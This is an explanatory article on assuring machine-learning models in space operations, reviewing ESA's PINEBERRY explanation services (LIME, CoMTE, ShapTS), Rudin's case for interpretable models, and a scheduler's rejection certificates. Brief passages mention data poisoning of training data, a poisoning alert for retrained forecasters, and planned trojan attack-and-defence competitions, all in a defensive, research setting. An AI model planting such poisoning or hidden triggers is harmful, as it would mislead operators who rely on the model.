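# Explanations as Evidence for the Assurance of AI in Space Systems: Trust, Regulatory Compliance and Model Auditing

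## AI functions in space systems and what assuring them means

Space agencies and satellite companies use machine learning to help run spacecraft, and many engineers want to use it for more. A training procedure produces a learned model by adjusting a program's internal numbers until its outputs fit example data, so programmers do not write the model's rules themselves. Before operators let such a model influence a mission, they want assurance, which means confidence, justified by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe and does its intended job. One proposal is to draw part of that evidence from explanations, which are accounts of why a model gave a particular output. Some engineers would rather use only models simple enough to read directly, while others would rely on tests and on conventional software that monitors the model from outside.

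### Four functions

Operators know the condition of a spacecraft through telemetry, the measurements it sends down about its own state, such as temperatures, currents and wheel speeds. Each GRACE Follow-On satellite has about 80,000 such parameters, according to *AI-based Novelty Detection in Space Operations* (2025), by Helmsauer, Del Moro and colleagues at the German control centre that flies the satellites. The traditional way to watch a parameter is to set an upper and a lower limit and sound an alarm when a reading crosses one, but a fault that develops within the limits triggers no alarm. An anomaly detector is a model that flags telemetry that departs from normal behaviour, whether or not it has crossed a limit. The European Space Agency (ESA) built an early one. ESA's *Novelty Detection* reports that the detector picked up an anomaly long before the limit checks did, and that the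 limit checks missed some anomalies altogether.

For example, the German centre's detector, ATHMoS, cuts a year of a parameter's history into overlapping windows of an hour and a half, about the length of one low orbit, and reduces each window to a short list of numbers, giving some 17,500 lists. Nobody has labelled the data as normal or faulty, so a clustering step first removes the obvious outliers. ATHMoS then compares each new window with its nearest neighbours among the old ones and gives it a novelty score. It issues a high-priority warning only if the deviation lasts over several windows.

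A missed anomaly can lead to partial or complete loss of the spacecraft, and a false alarm wastes engineers' time. *Toward Deployable Satellite Anomaly Detection* (Nguyen, Rozenberg and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of error for five detectors on real ESA telemetry. On the full set of channels from one mission, 83 per cent of the best detector's alarms were correct, and it caught 63 per cent of the anomalous events. The same design caught only about 1 per cent of events when trained and tested on six channels.

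Telemetry forecasting predicts future readings from recent ones, such as a battery's charge over the next few orbits. *Towards Explainable and Secure AI for Space Mission Operations* (Kotowski, Wilczyński and colleagues, 2025) describes an ESA-funded project that built services to explain forecasting models. It mentions mission planning and system monitoring as work that forecasts support. The consequences of an error depend on how the forecast is used. If a forecast overestimates the battery's charge, a planner who trusts it could schedule an instrument when the battery cannot power it. Some anomaly detectors compare each reading with a forecast, and they will miss a slow fault if the forecast has drifted along with it.

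Vision-based navigation uses camera images to estimate a vehicle's position relative to a docking target, a landing site or the surrounding terrain, or to map the hazards ahead. *Space AI* (Wang, 2025) describes how the Mars rovers Curiosity and Perseverance use machine vision and onboard hazard assessment to cross rough ground without waiting for instructions from Earth. Satellites can also use cameras for rendezvous and docking (Frakes, Melbourne and colleagues, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence and the Space Enterprise*). A wrong position estimate close to another object can cause a collision, and there may be no time for a person to step in. Mission teams do look for ways to keep a person available. SpaceOps' conference list *Artificial Intelligence for Space Operations (AI)* includes a paper on a "ground-in-the-loop" backup for the vision-based navigation of SLIM, a Japanese Moon lander.

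Observation scheduling determines what a satellite observes and when. It takes in the wanted targets, the orbit, the limits on power and memory and, increasingly, fresh images, and produces a timetable or a pointing command. Planning is usually done on the ground, but *Spacecraft Autonomy through Computer Vision and Onboard Planning* (Kacker, 2025) explains that conditions can change before the picture is taken. In July 2025, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory tested onboard planning on a commercial satellite. The satellite took an image of the ground ahead, an onboard model analysed it, and the software chose where to point the instrument, all in less than 90 seconds and without human involvement (NASA JPL, *How NASA Is Testing AI to Make Earth Observing Satellites Smarter*). If the aim is to avoid clouds, a wrong output wastes one picture. Missing a new wildfire is more serious because the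 fire may have spread a long way by the next pass.

The consequences of an AI failure in a space system range from a spoiled image to a lost vehicle, and it would be odd to ask for the same evidence in both cases.

### What is different about space

Wang argues that space missions cannot count on the plentiful data, easy maintenance, fast links and frequent human oversight that most AI researchers take for granted. Operators can update an ordinary satellite's software in orbit, but they cannot repair its hardware. If a sensor degrades, the model has to work with readings unlike those it was trained on.

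Failures are also rare, so models have few examples to learn from. Collision avoidance is the clearest case. Large constellations already plan their own avoidance manoeuvres, but Frakes and colleagues report that they use classic deterministic algorithms, mainly because there is almost no data on which of the many thousands of close approaches would have ended in a collision. The situation is a little better for telemetry, where ESA has published a labelled data set from three missions, with over three billion data points from more than 30 years of operation. The labels matter a great deal. When Nguyen and colleagues trained two detectors without them, more than nine in ten of their alarms on the full set of channels were false.

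Normal behaviour also shifts as parts age, seasons change, and operators carry out manoeuvres that look like faults to a detector. The German centre therefore keeps two models for each parameter. It retrains one every week on the latest year of data and the other every day on the latest month. This is sensible engineering, but it makes the result harder to vouch for, because the model an assessor examined last month is no longer the one in use.

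Distance and hardware also limit how explanations can be used. A radio signal from Mars takes between about three and 22 minutes to reach Earth, and many satellites in low orbit are in contact with a ground station for only part of each orbit. If an onboard model acts in seconds, its explanation will reach a person after the fact, so that person can use it to review the action but not to approve it. Radiation-hardened processors are slow, so Frakes and colleagues expect developers to train models on the ground and adjust them with flight data after launch. Many explanation methods run a model repeatedly on altered inputs, and a flight computer may not have the spare capacity for that.

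### How far such models are in use in 2026

Learned models are in use on the ground, mostly to advise people. ATHMoS has run since 2022 for two German radar satellites, TerraSAR-X and TanDEM-X, and covers more than 1,000 parameters. It processes archived data in daily batches and issues no commands. ESA's European Space Operations Centre (ESOC) in Darmstadt has a health-monitoring suite for anomaly detection and forecasting, which *Artificial Intelligence for mission operations automation roadmap* (De Canio, Ntagiou et al., 2025) calls "operational as beta products". The paper also reports that AI planning for the XMM-Newton space telescope cut the time staff spend on repetitive tasks by a factor of three to seven.

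Kotowski and colleagues were less optimistic at the same conference in May 2025. They described AI in space operations as having a relatively low level of technical readiness and as "not widely adopted", so much so that they had trouble finding real cases to work on. The two papers share an author, Evridiki Ntagiou of ESOC. Both are probably right, because a control centre can have a tool installed, and staff who like it, without depending on it. As late as July 2026, Nguyen and colleagues wrote that many monitoring systems rely on threshold alarms.

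Onboard AI is at more varied stages of use. The Mars rovers have driven themselves for years, but much of the other news is about tests. SatNews reported that two companies tested an AI pilot on a satellite in low Earth orbit in August 2026 (*Shield AI and Sedaro Validate On-Orbit AI Pilot and Edge Autonomy*, 2026), and that the Dublin company Ubotica was at the demonstration stage with onboard scheduling in November (*Ubotica Demonstrates Autonomous Onboard Satellite Scheduling for Maritime Surveillance*, 2026). Image processing is further along. In *AI just reached production in European space*, a trade journalist's account of an industry meeting, David (2026) describes vendors presenting deployed products where they used to bring demos. His main example is a Ubotica model that finds ships in a two-gigabyte image and sends down a couple of hundred bytes about each result. These are vendors'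 accounts of their own products, but the move towards deployment is clear enough. Outside rover driving, the onboard models furthest into service process images, and their mistakes do not normally endanger the spacecraft.

### Why the usual methods of assurance fall short

Engineers get most of their evidence from verification, which checks that what they built matches its specification, and validation, which checks that it meets the requirements it was built for. The European Cooperation for Space Standardization (ECSS), which writes the engineering standards for European space projects, has adapted both terms to learned models in its *Machine learning handbook* (2024). There, verification includes checking that the finished software gives outputs consistent with those of the trained model, and validation covers the data as well as the model.

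In explicitly programmed software, a reviewer can trace each requirement to lines of code and from there to a test. The reviewer can also read the code and work out what it will do in cases that nobody tested. This matters because testing alone cannot demonstrate the low failure rates that safety engineers work with. ECSS quotes an aviation target of less than one catastrophic event per billion flight hours. Supporting that figure with 95 per cent confidence would take about three billion hours of testing without such an event.

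A learned model breaks this chain early on. Engineers often use machine learning because they cannot write the requirement down, as with the patterns of pixels that make up a dangerous boulder. The model's behaviour is then encoded in a large set of numbers, and ECSS concedes that inspecting the code makes no sense for many of the more complex models. The training data determines much of the behaviour, but the existing list of software quality characteristics omits data quality. It is also usually infeasible to check everything a model might do. Projects are advised to apply the older standards as far as possible, and the handbook does not cover life-critical software.

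The biggest loss is code review, which provided the evidence about untested cases. Explanations are supposed to fill this gap.

### Explanations and the people who would use them

ESOC's project distinguishes between explainability, interpretability and transparency, which writers on AI often use interchangeably. Explainability is the ability to give understandable reasons for a model's decisions or behaviour, with a focus on understanding them after the event. Interpretability is the degree to which a person can directly understand how the model works, which in practice means choosing simpler models. Transparency is openness about how people built, trained and operate the system, including where the data came from. If a detector raises an alarm about a battery, a report that the alarm came mainly from a rise in temperature is an example of explainability. The detector is interpretable if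 it is a short list of rules that an engineer can follow by hand. A record of which year of telemetry was used to build it, and who removed the outliers, provides transparency, and a project can supply that record even for a model that no one understands. ECSS defines explainability broadly enough to include interpretable models.

Most of the explanations on offer are post-hoc, meaning that a separate method produces them after the model has been trained. They come in a few main kinds:

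- An attribution gives each input a score for how much it contributed to the output, and for an image the scores can form a map laid over the picture.
- A surrogate is a simple model fitted to imitate the complicated one in the neighbourhood of a single case.
- A counterfactual is a changed input, as close as possible to the real one, that would have produced a different output, such as the temperature curve that would not have set off the alarm.
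- An example-based explanation puts the case next to similar ones from the training data.

Different readers need different explanations of an anomaly warning. A spacecraft operations manager has to decide quickly how to respond and wants a short statement of the anomaly and its likely cause. The operations engineer who investigates it needs a list of the affected parameters and a comparison with normal signals. AI engineers examine the model itself to find out why it raises false alarms and to improve it. Kotowski and colleagues designed their anomaly-detection service for these three groups.

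They do not name outside assessors among the service's users, although auditing is one of its stated purposes. Outside assessors, such as certification bodies, customers' procurement officers and accident investigators, did not build the model and do not work with it every day. According to David, European defence buyers need to be able to review an incident six months later and trace any decision back to an accountable human. One speaker at the same meeting recommended extracting the information from satellite images on board and then deleting the images. This saves bandwidth and storage, but it would leave an investigator with no way to check what the model missed.

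Besides debugging, which concerns developers, the ESOC project claims three uses for its explanations of anomaly detectors: building users' trust, ensuring regulatory compliance, and auditing models to verify that predictions rest on "relevant and fair factors". Each use needs different evidence. Trust concerns how people behave, and greater confidence is not a benefit in itself, so a study should measure whether operators who see explanations accept more correct outputs and reject more incorrect ones. Assessing compliance requires reading what a law or standard demands and checking whether an explanation supplies it. A rule that asks only for an explanation might be satisfied by an inaccurate one. The auditing claim concerns what happens inside the model, and a fair test is to plant a known fault and see whether explanations reveal it. Good results for one use are weak evidence for the others,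 because a clear and persuasive explanation that misdescribes the model could win an operator's trust and lead an auditor to approve a faulty detector.

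## The case for explanations: ESA's explanation services and what they are meant to show

These claims come from PINEBERRY, a project under the ESA contract "Assurance for Space Domain AI Applications". KP Labs, a Polish space company, leads the technical work. A group at Warsaw University of Technology under Przemysław Biecek contributes research on explanation and security, and ESOC checks the results against mission scenarios. The team starts from the problem that models do well in trials but few control rooms adopt them. Kotowski and colleagues cite a survey of spacecraft operators that identified lack of trust and the models' black-box character as key barriers. They propose adding explanations from outside as "a layer of assurance", without changing the models.

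In KP Labs' *PINEBERRY* (2025), project leader Krzysztof Kotowski says that every decision an autonomous system makes in space "must be secure and transparent". The invitation to a related workshop, ESA Φ-Lab's *EASi Workshop // HYPERVIEW2*, explains that users need to know why a model predicts something as well as what it predicts, and that "without transparency, we risk losing trust in these systems".

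### A catalogue and four services

The first phase of PINEBERRY produced two reference documents, one on explanation and one on security, according to Warsaw University of Technology's *AI experts from WUT in the PINEBERRY project*. The explanation catalogue covers tables, images, text and time series (readings in time order, such as telemetry). It covers each separately because most methods alter an input and observe the output, and the changes that make sense for a photograph don't make sense for a temperature curve. For each kind of data, it describes attributions, counterfactuals, interpretable models and sensitivity analysis, which tracks how the output changes as an input varies. Anyone can read PINEBERRY's *Graphical Introduction to eXplainable AI Techniques for Space Applications* (2025), but the full catalogue is open only to registered users from ESA member states.

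PINEBERRY's *Graphical Introduction to AI Security Risks for Space Applications* (2025) does the same for the security catalogue. Its nine risks include data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with the training data, and overreliance, in which people accept outputs they should question.

The team then built four services, for anomaly detection, telemetry forecasting, ship detection in radar images, and summaries of mission documents. It wants users to reach all four through one interface. A user would specify the model, the sample to explain, the level of detail, and context such as the mission and the user's role, and the interface would pick a suitable method. The anomaly service sends inputs to the server that runs the detector and reads the outputs. Because it doesn't need access to the detector's internals, it can work with a detector from any supplier that follows the agreed format.

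The anomaly service has four purposes: trust, compliance, debugging and an audit for "relevant and fair factors". Kotowski and colleagues describe trust as "increasing user confidence in model predictions" and expect compliance to come "through transparent and explainable outputs". How far the service can achieve these purposes depends on its underlying methods.

### Explaining an alarm: LIME and CoMTE

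For each alarm, the service uses LIME to rank the telemetry parameters by importance and CoMTE to show what normal signals would have looked like.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), relies on the idea that a model too complicated to describe as a whole may still behave simply in the neighbourhood of one input. Suppose a detector raises an alarm on an hour of telemetry with 20 channels, each channel being the record of one parameter. LIME can treat each channel as a switch. It makes several thousand altered copies of the hour, turns off a random selection of switches in each, and puts neutral filler values in place of the missing channels. It runs the detector on every copy and records the anomaly score. Then it fits a simple weighted sum to those scores, with one weight per channel, and gives more influence to the copies that are closest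 to the original. In symbols, it looks for the weighted sum $g$ that minimises

$$\sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z)-g(z')\bigr)^2$$

where $f(z)$ is the detector's score for an altered copy $z$, $z'$ is the list of switches that are on in that copy, and $\pi_x(z)$ is larger the closer $z$ is to the original input $x$. A cap on the number of non-zero weights keeps the result short. The weights are the explanation: if battery temperature has a large positive weight and the other weights are small, the alarm came mainly from battery temperature, at least according to LIME.

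The "at least" matters because the weighted sum is only an approximation. Ribeiro and colleagues accept that there may be no weighted sum that fits well if the model behaves in a complicated way even for inputs close to the one being explained. They suggest measuring how well the sum fits and showing the result to the user.

Telemetry raises a further difficulty. Channels are tied together by physics, and so are successive readings in one channel, so random changes can easily produce a spacecraft that could not exist. Ates, Aksar and colleagues (2020), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning on Multivariate Time Series Data*, made this objection to LIME and proposed the method now known as CoMTE. They worked with telemetry from supercomputers, where a single sample can have more than 800 channels. For an alarm, CoMTE works like this:

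1. Search the training data for examples that resemble the alarming sample and that the model correctly classes as normal.
2. Take one of those examples and try copying its channels into the sample, one whole channel at a time. Keep the swap that most increases the model's probability for "normal".
3. Repeat with the remaining channels until that probability passes 95 per cent.
4. Do the same with a few other normal examples and keep the best result, preferably one with no more than three swaps.

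The swapped channels are the explanation. An engineer sees each channel's actual curve next to the normal curve that would have cleared the alarm, and can also look up the logs from the normal period. Ates and colleagues proved that finding the best set of swaps is NP-hard, so there is probably no fast method that works in every case, and CoMTE searches for a good set instead.

Their best example is a memory leak, in which a program keeps claiming memory and never releases it. CoMTE explained the model's diagnosis with two channels, while a rival method based on Shapley values, which the next part explains, listed 187 features with very similar scores. One channel recorded repeated requests for memory, which made immediate sense. The other counted successful requests for unusually large blocks, which a memory leak need not produce. The researchers concluded that their training data probably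 lacked machines with fragmented memory, where such requests fail. The explanation therefore led them to a weakness in the data even though the model's answer was correct. PINEBERRY's team hopes debugging and auditing will uncover such weaknesses.

CoMTE can also produce unrealistic samples. Each curve in the altered sample comes from a real recording, but the curves may never have occurred together. On a satellite, CoMTE could pair the heater current from one orbit with the temperature from another. It also assumes that the model gives a probability for each class, while many anomaly detectors give only an error score. To address this in one experiment, Ates and colleagues converted the score into a probability around the alarm threshold.

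### Explaining a forecast: ShapTS and the Shapley value

A forecast has no alarm to clear, so the forecasting service asks which stretches of past telemetry influenced the prediction. Its method, ShapTS, is PINEBERRY's own. It divides the telemetry that the forecaster receives into time windows and gives each window a Shapley value. (Franco de la Peña and colleagues at the University of Murcia developed a separate method with the confusingly similar name ShaTS.)

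The Shapley value comes from cooperative game theory, where it divides a group's winnings among its members. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, turned it into a general tool for explaining models. In ShapTS the members are the windows and the winnings are the forecast. The value for window $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|N|-|S|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

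$N$ is the full set of windows, $S$ is any group of windows that leaves out $i$, and $v(S)$ is the model's output when it receives only the windows in $S$. The term in square brackets is the change in output when window $i$ is added to $S$. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the windows in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$.

An invented case with two windows, A and B, makes this easier to follow. A forecaster predicts that a component will warm by 10 degrees. With neither window it predicts no warming, with A alone 4 degrees, and with B alone none. There are two orders in which to supply the windows:

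| Order | Added by A | Added by B |
|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 4 | 6 |
| B first, then A | 10 | 0 |
| Average | 7 | 3 |

So A gets 7 and B gets 3, which add up to the forecast of 10. B gets a share even though it has no effect alone, because it adds 6 degrees once A is present. The scores don't show that B's effect depends on A, so an engineer who saw only the scores could reasonably think that B alone would cause 3 degrees of warming.

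Unlike most explanation methods, Shapley values are supported by a theorem. Lundberg and Lee considered explanations that, like LIME's, are a sum of one score per input. They required that the scores, plus a starting value for when no inputs are known, add up to the model's output, that a missing input score zero, and that an input's score never fall when the model changes so that the input contributes more. Only Shapley values satisfy all three conditions. LIME with its usual settings does not, which is a reason to prefer Shapley values when the exact scores will matter to an assessor.

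However, the theorem takes $v(S)$ as given. Most models cannot run with part of their input missing, so someone must choose what to fill the gap with. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that this choice remains open and can change the result. In the invented case, suppose that filling window B with a different "typical" signal raises the forecast with A alone from 4 degrees to 8, and nothing else changes. A now gets 9 and B gets 1, though the model and the telemetry are the same. *ShaTS* (Franco de la Peña, Perales Gómez and Fernández Maimó, 2025) reviews the common choices. A fixed filler such as zero or the mean can bias the scores if it is unlike real data, and drawing the missing values at random ignores the links between inputs. Kotowski and colleagues do not specify which filler ShapTS uses.

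The size of the windows is a choice too. An exact calculation needs every combination of windows, which is 1,024 combinations for ten windows and more than a million for 20, so it is impractical for thousands of separate readings. Wider windows reduce the computation but show less precisely which readings mattered. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (2025) compares eight ways of dividing a series, the simplest of which is into equal lengths.

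PINEBERRY also uses ShapTS for security. When engineers retrain a forecaster, the service compares the windows that the old and new versions rely on. In the team's demonstration, the old model relied on the normal part of a signal and the retrained one mainly on abnormal peaks, which the team interpreted as a possible sign of poisoned training data. This use is less demanding than most because an alert only has to prompt someone to investigate the changed model. But seasonal changes and ageing parts could also shift the scores, so a useful alert needs a threshold based on experience.

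### Radar images and document summaries

The ship-detection service is for engineers at ESTEC, ESA's technical centre in the Netherlands, who train models to find ships in synthetic-aperture radar data. This data normally goes through heavy processing before it looks like a picture. The team has one model that works on the processed images and another that works on the raw echoes. The service offers six attribution methods and produces maps that score each pixel's importance for a detection. Developers can use the service to compare the two models, or to investigate why one reports a "ghost ship" where there is only water. Kotowski and colleagues report that the service gave "actionable insights", but they do not describe a fault it found or a correction that followed.

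The fourth service covers language models that summarise mission reports or answer questions about them. For each bullet point in a summary, it picks out the three source passages that most influenced the model, each with a score between 0 and 1, so a reader can compare the claim with its source. One of its two methods uses the model's attention weights, which govern how much each word draws on the others. The second method removes passages and measures how the output changes.

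The published demonstration concerns a sentence about the Earth's place in the solar system, its magnetic field and its ability to support life. The top two passages support the sentence. The third, with a score of 0.40, is about how much of the planet's surface is covered by water, which isn't in the answer. That passage may well have influenced the model, but it doesn't support the claim, and a reader in a hurry could mistake influence for support.

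### Why a good test score may not be enough

These tools are useful, but treating their output as assurance evidence also requires a reason to think that ordinary testing misses something. Proponents argue, with good reason, that it does, because a model can pass its tests by relying on patterns that will not hold in service.

Ribeiro and colleagues, for example, trained a model to sort newsgroup posts into those about Christianity and those about atheism. It was right on 94 per cent of the posts held back for testing, but LIME's explanations showed that it relied on words from message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class. The researchers removed many such words and trained a second model. It scored lower on the held-back posts, at 88.6 per cent, but got 69 per cent of web pages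 about the same subjects right, compared with 57.3 per cent for the first model. Anyone who chose by test score would have picked the worse model, but participants with no training in machine learning were good at picking the better one after seeing explanations for a handful of documents.

The same thing could happen with telemetry. Suppose that every labelled battery fault in a satellite's archive happened during eclipse season, when the satellite regularly passes through the Earth's shadow. A detector could learn to recognise eclipses instead of faults. If engineers split the archive at random into training and test data, both sets would contain the coincidence, and the detector would still score very well. An explanation that ranked the sun sensor as the most important input to a battery alarm would at least give engineers a reason to investigate.

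In *Model Science*, Biecek and Samek (2025) call such models right for the wrong reason and rank evaluations by how likely they are to detect one. Testing on a random split of the data is level 2. Level 3 uses data from another period, place or device. At levels 4 and 5, testers search for inputs that make the model fail, with limited access to its workings at level 4 and full access at level 5. Biecek and Samek see explanation as a way to question a model as well as to justify its predictions. Biecek's group has tried this on space data in a 2024 workshop paper, listed on its *MI²Space* page, that used explanations to look for flaws in a model that estimates soil properties from satellite-type images.

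In *Explainable AI* (2026), Vinuesa, Brunton and Mengaldo extend the argument to certification, where they want engineers and regulators to move from "trust by performance" to "trust by understanding". Before a conventional aircraft part flies, inspectors can examine its structure as well as its test record, and if it fails, investigators can usually trace the cause. Explanations would let assessors inspect a learned model in a similar way. Assessors would check whether the explanations agree with known physics, watch how they change under unusual conditions, and treat inconsistent explanations as a sign that the model is unsure. Vinuesa and colleagues add that performance still counts, and that explanations can be "illusory" and must themselves be validated. They report no trial of the proposal on a real certification case.

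In the newsgroup example, an ordinary test also exposed the first model's weakness, once the researchers had collected a separate set of web pages. The example is therefore evidence against weak tests more than against testing itself. The argument for explanations is strongest where nobody can collect better test data, which is often the case in space operations. Failures are rare, each spacecraft differs from the last, and engineers who approve a model in year two cannot yet test it under the conditions of year eight. An engineer who can see that a detector relies on eclipses does not have to wait for a battery fault in another season to discover the weakness.

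### From explanation to trust, compliance and audit

Explanations are meant to build trust by letting operations engineers check an alarm against their knowledge of how the spacecraft behaves. An engineer can act on the alarm if the reasons given for it make sense and dismiss it if they do not. Over time, the argument goes, operators come to rely on a model they would otherwise have ignored. This assumes that the reasons shown are the ones that led the model to raise the alarm, that the engineer has time to read them, and that an expert can recognise a bad reason. It also assumes that explanations lower confidence in a poor model as well as raising it in a good one. PINEBERRY's stated aim covers only raising confidence, even though the project lists overreliance as a security risk.

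There is some evidence that explanations can reduce trust in a bad model. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad model to tell wolves from huskies, using pictures in which only the wolves had snow behind them. They showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine-learning course. Ten students trusted the model at first, and three did after seeing explanations that highlighted the snow. The number who mentioned snow or background as a possible factor rose from 12 to 25. This is encouraging, but anybody could recognise the fault in a picture. The students also answered the same questions twice, which may have prompted some of them to look harder. The experiment didn't include a sound model, so it doesn't show whether explanations would have reduced trust in that too.

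The argument for compliance is that rules on AI increasingly call for transparency, and the service produces a report on each decision that an organisation can file and show to an authority. The argument would also have to show that a legal rule applies to the system in question, that the rule requires reasons for individual outputs, and that the authority will accept an approximation made after the fact. Kotowski and colleagues name no provision that their reports would satisfy. Their own definitions connect compliance, traceability and auditing with transparency, which a project can mostly provide through good records, without LIME or CoMTE.

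Auditing is the most demanding of the proposed uses of explanations. An auditor collects explanations for a range of cases, checks the factors in them against engineering knowledge, and approves the model if they are all relevant. Finding a bad factor is easier than justifying approval, because one clear case of a battery alarm driven by the sun sensor is enough to justify further tests. For approval, the explanations must be accurate and include every factor the model uses, and the cases must include the ones where the model would go wrong. Ribeiro and colleagues address the choice of cases with a procedure that selects a small set whose explanations cover as many of the important inputs as possible. It can only select from the available data, so it will not produce the eclipse-free battery fault that the archive lacks. The auditor also needs a standard for "relevant" and for "fair", but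 PINEBERRY's paper defines neither, and it is unclear what fairness would mean for a component such as a reaction wheel.

All three arguments depend on the accuracy of the explanations, and the trust and audit arguments also depend on the skill of the person reading them. Accuracy matters less for debugging, because a developer misled by an explanation loses a few hours and will normally discover the mistake by changing the model and testing it again.

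### What the team tested and what it left unmeasured

PINEBERRY's team tried the anomaly service on a public data set called CATS (Controlled Anomalies Time Series). The detector was DC-VAE, a neural network that other researchers had developed for data from mobile-phone networks. Expert users had helped design the report format in workshops, and spacecraft operations engineers reviewed the results. For the forecasting service, the team used the ESA telemetry data set described earlier and a neural forecaster called N-HiTS. The team ran the software in ESOC's computing environment and in 2025 was working to connect it to the centre's AI platform.

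The expert review is decent evidence that the reports are readable and cover what engineers want to know. It is weaker evidence that they are accurate, because an engineer is likely to approve of an explanation that names the expected channel, whether or not the detector used that channel. Kotowski and colleagues do not measure how closely the explanations match the detector's behaviour or compare engineers' decisions with and without explanations. They also do not report how many engineers took part or where they disagreed. Earlier work on CoMTE does not supply the missing evidence, since Ates and colleagues left studies with system administrators for the future. The controlled anomalies in the data should make it possible to check how often an explanation points to the channel where a fault began, but Kotowski and colleagues published no such score.

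The authors also describe explanation methods as immature and say that few suitable ones work with all models. Explaining a language model's output is slow, and they had no real cases to calibrate the poisoning alert. They keep the human operator in the process and present the explanations as extra information for that person. KP Labs planned competitions for 2025 in which outsiders would attack and defend models, including ones with hidden trojans.

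The team intends its catalogues to be used in a revision of the ECSS handbook and in checklists for ESA's AI projects. ESA has since funded KP Labs and Airbus Defence and Space to develop a broader framework for verifying and validating machine learning, with trials on telemetry anomaly detection, vision-based navigation and Earth observation.

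## The case for using only models that can be explained directly

PINEBERRY's services leave a model as it is and add an explanation of its behaviour afterwards. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Cynthia Rudin (2018) argues that this is the wrong approach when errors have serious consequences. She wants developers to build a model that people can read from the start, such as a short list of rules, a points system, or a curve that can only rise with temperature. Such a model is its own explanation, so the explanation cannot differ from what the model does.

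### Rudin's argument

Many engineers accept opaque models because they expect them to be more accurate. Rudin calls this a myth, at least for data made up of meaningful measurements. One of her examples is COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether a person will be arrested again. It takes in more than 130 factors. A program called CORELS found three rules that do about as well on data from a Florida county. They predict an arrest if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three priors. CORELS looks for the list of rules that minimises

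$$\text{share of training cases misclassified}+\lambda\times\text{number of rules}$$

With $\lambda$ at 0.01, an extra rule has to cut the error by at least one percentage point to earn its place.

Rudin also draws on her own work predicting failures in New York's electrical grid. On a fixed set of data, the algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent. The team gained much more by reading its models to find and correct mistakes in the data.

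Rudin expects good readable models to exist in other fields because many different models usually fit finite data about equally well. The larger and more varied this set of models is, the more likely it is to contain a simple one. The argument is plausible, but it doesn't guarantee that a simple model exists in every case. Rudin accepts that finding one can take heavy computation and a lot of help from experts in the field.

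Her other main argument concerns faithfulness, or how accurately an explanation describes what the model computes. If an explanation reproduced a model perfectly, nobody would need the original model, so every explanation must be wrong somewhere. One that agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time is wrong in one case in ten, and the user cannot tell which. An explanation can also match the model's outputs while relying on different inputs. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS's scores, found that their model used race, and accused COMPAS of using it too. Rudin thinks COMPAS quite possibly does not depend on race, except through its correlation with age and criminal history. An explanation of a spacecraft model could make the same mistake with a heater's current and the temperature beside it, which rise together.

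Rudin proposes two rules that regulators could adopt. The stronger rule would ban opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions when a readable model performs equally well. The weaker rule would require anyone who introduces an opaque model to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. A space agency could write the weaker rule into its contracts and still allow opaque models.

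### Replies to Rudin

Many people now agree with her, though there are good replies to her argument. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), a survey that Rudin co-wrote, repeats the warning that explanations can create misplaced trust. Even *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) acknowledges that a "profound degree of pessimism" about such explanations now prevails in medicine and beyond.

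The claim that every explanation must be wrong somewhere applies to explanations that imitate the whole model. A CoMTE counterfactual makes a narrower claim, that replacing two particular channels with two particular curves would clear the alarm. Anyone can check this by running the detector, and it can be exactly true even if nobody understands the model. Rudin also objects to counterfactuals because the smallest change differs from person to person and does not help a user weigh facts the model never received. This objection is fair for someone who has to make a decision, but it matters less for an auditor, who may learn enough from a single counterfactual that points to the sun sensor.

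One of Rudin's own examples also supports the use of explanations. A neural network that read chest X-rays had learned to use the word "portable" on the image, which indicated the type of machine, not the patient's condition. She writes that an interpretable model, "or even an explainable model", would have exposed the problem.

Rudin's experience is mostly with courts, hospitals, power grids and lending, where the data often come as a table of named quantities. She has not yet encountered a high-stakes application that needs a fully opaque model, but a spacecraft's camera produces images, which are very different from tables. Cost is another difficulty, because a control centre with a working detector would have to pay experts to build a new one. Rudin answers that in high-stakes work the experts' time costs less than a flawed model, which is hard to dispute when such a model could lead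 to the loss of a satellite.

### Explaining why a scheduler rejected a request

Observation scheduling suits Rudin's position well because engineers can write the rules down. The satellite must be above the target, must not overflow its memory, and must later contact a ground station to deliver the image. A program called a solver then searches for the most valuable timetable that obeys all the rules. Anyone can check the timetable against the rules, although nobody can follow every step of the search.

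Najeeb Khan (2026), in *Why Not?*, uses this to explain rejections. His program gives the operator a certificate, meaning a short list of rules that together make the request impossible. It works like this:

1. Force the rejected request into the plan. If no valid plan exists with the request in it, the rules contain a contradiction.
2. Remove one constraint and ask the solver again.
3. If there is still no valid plan, leave that constraint out for good. If a valid plan appears, put the constraint back.
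4. Repeat until every constraint has had its turn.

The remaining constraints form a minimal contradictory set. No plan can satisfy all of them and the request, but removing any one constraint would make a valid plan possible.

Take an invented case. An operator wants a two-gigabyte image of a volcano. The satellite already has seven gigabytes in memory and passes over the volcano at 09:00, 10:30 and 15:00. There are four constraints:

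- **Memory:** the satellite can store at most eight gigabytes.
- **Deadline:** it must take the image before noon.
- **Contact:** it can send data down only at 13:00, when it passes a ground station.
- **Cloud:** it must not take images through heavy cloud, which the forecast shows for 10:30.

With the request forced in, no valid plan exists. The program then tests the constraints in turn:

| Constraint removed | Can the satellite take the image? | Result |
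|---|---|---|
| Cloud | No, the memory would overflow at 10:30 as well | Leave out |
| Memory | Yes, at 09:00 | Put back |
| Deadline | Yes, at 15:00, after emptying its memory | Put back |
| Contact | Yes, at 09:00, after sending data earlier | Put back |

The certificate lists memory, deadline and ground contact, so the operator can ask the customer for a later deadline or book an earlier contact, and knows that accepting more cloud cover would not help.

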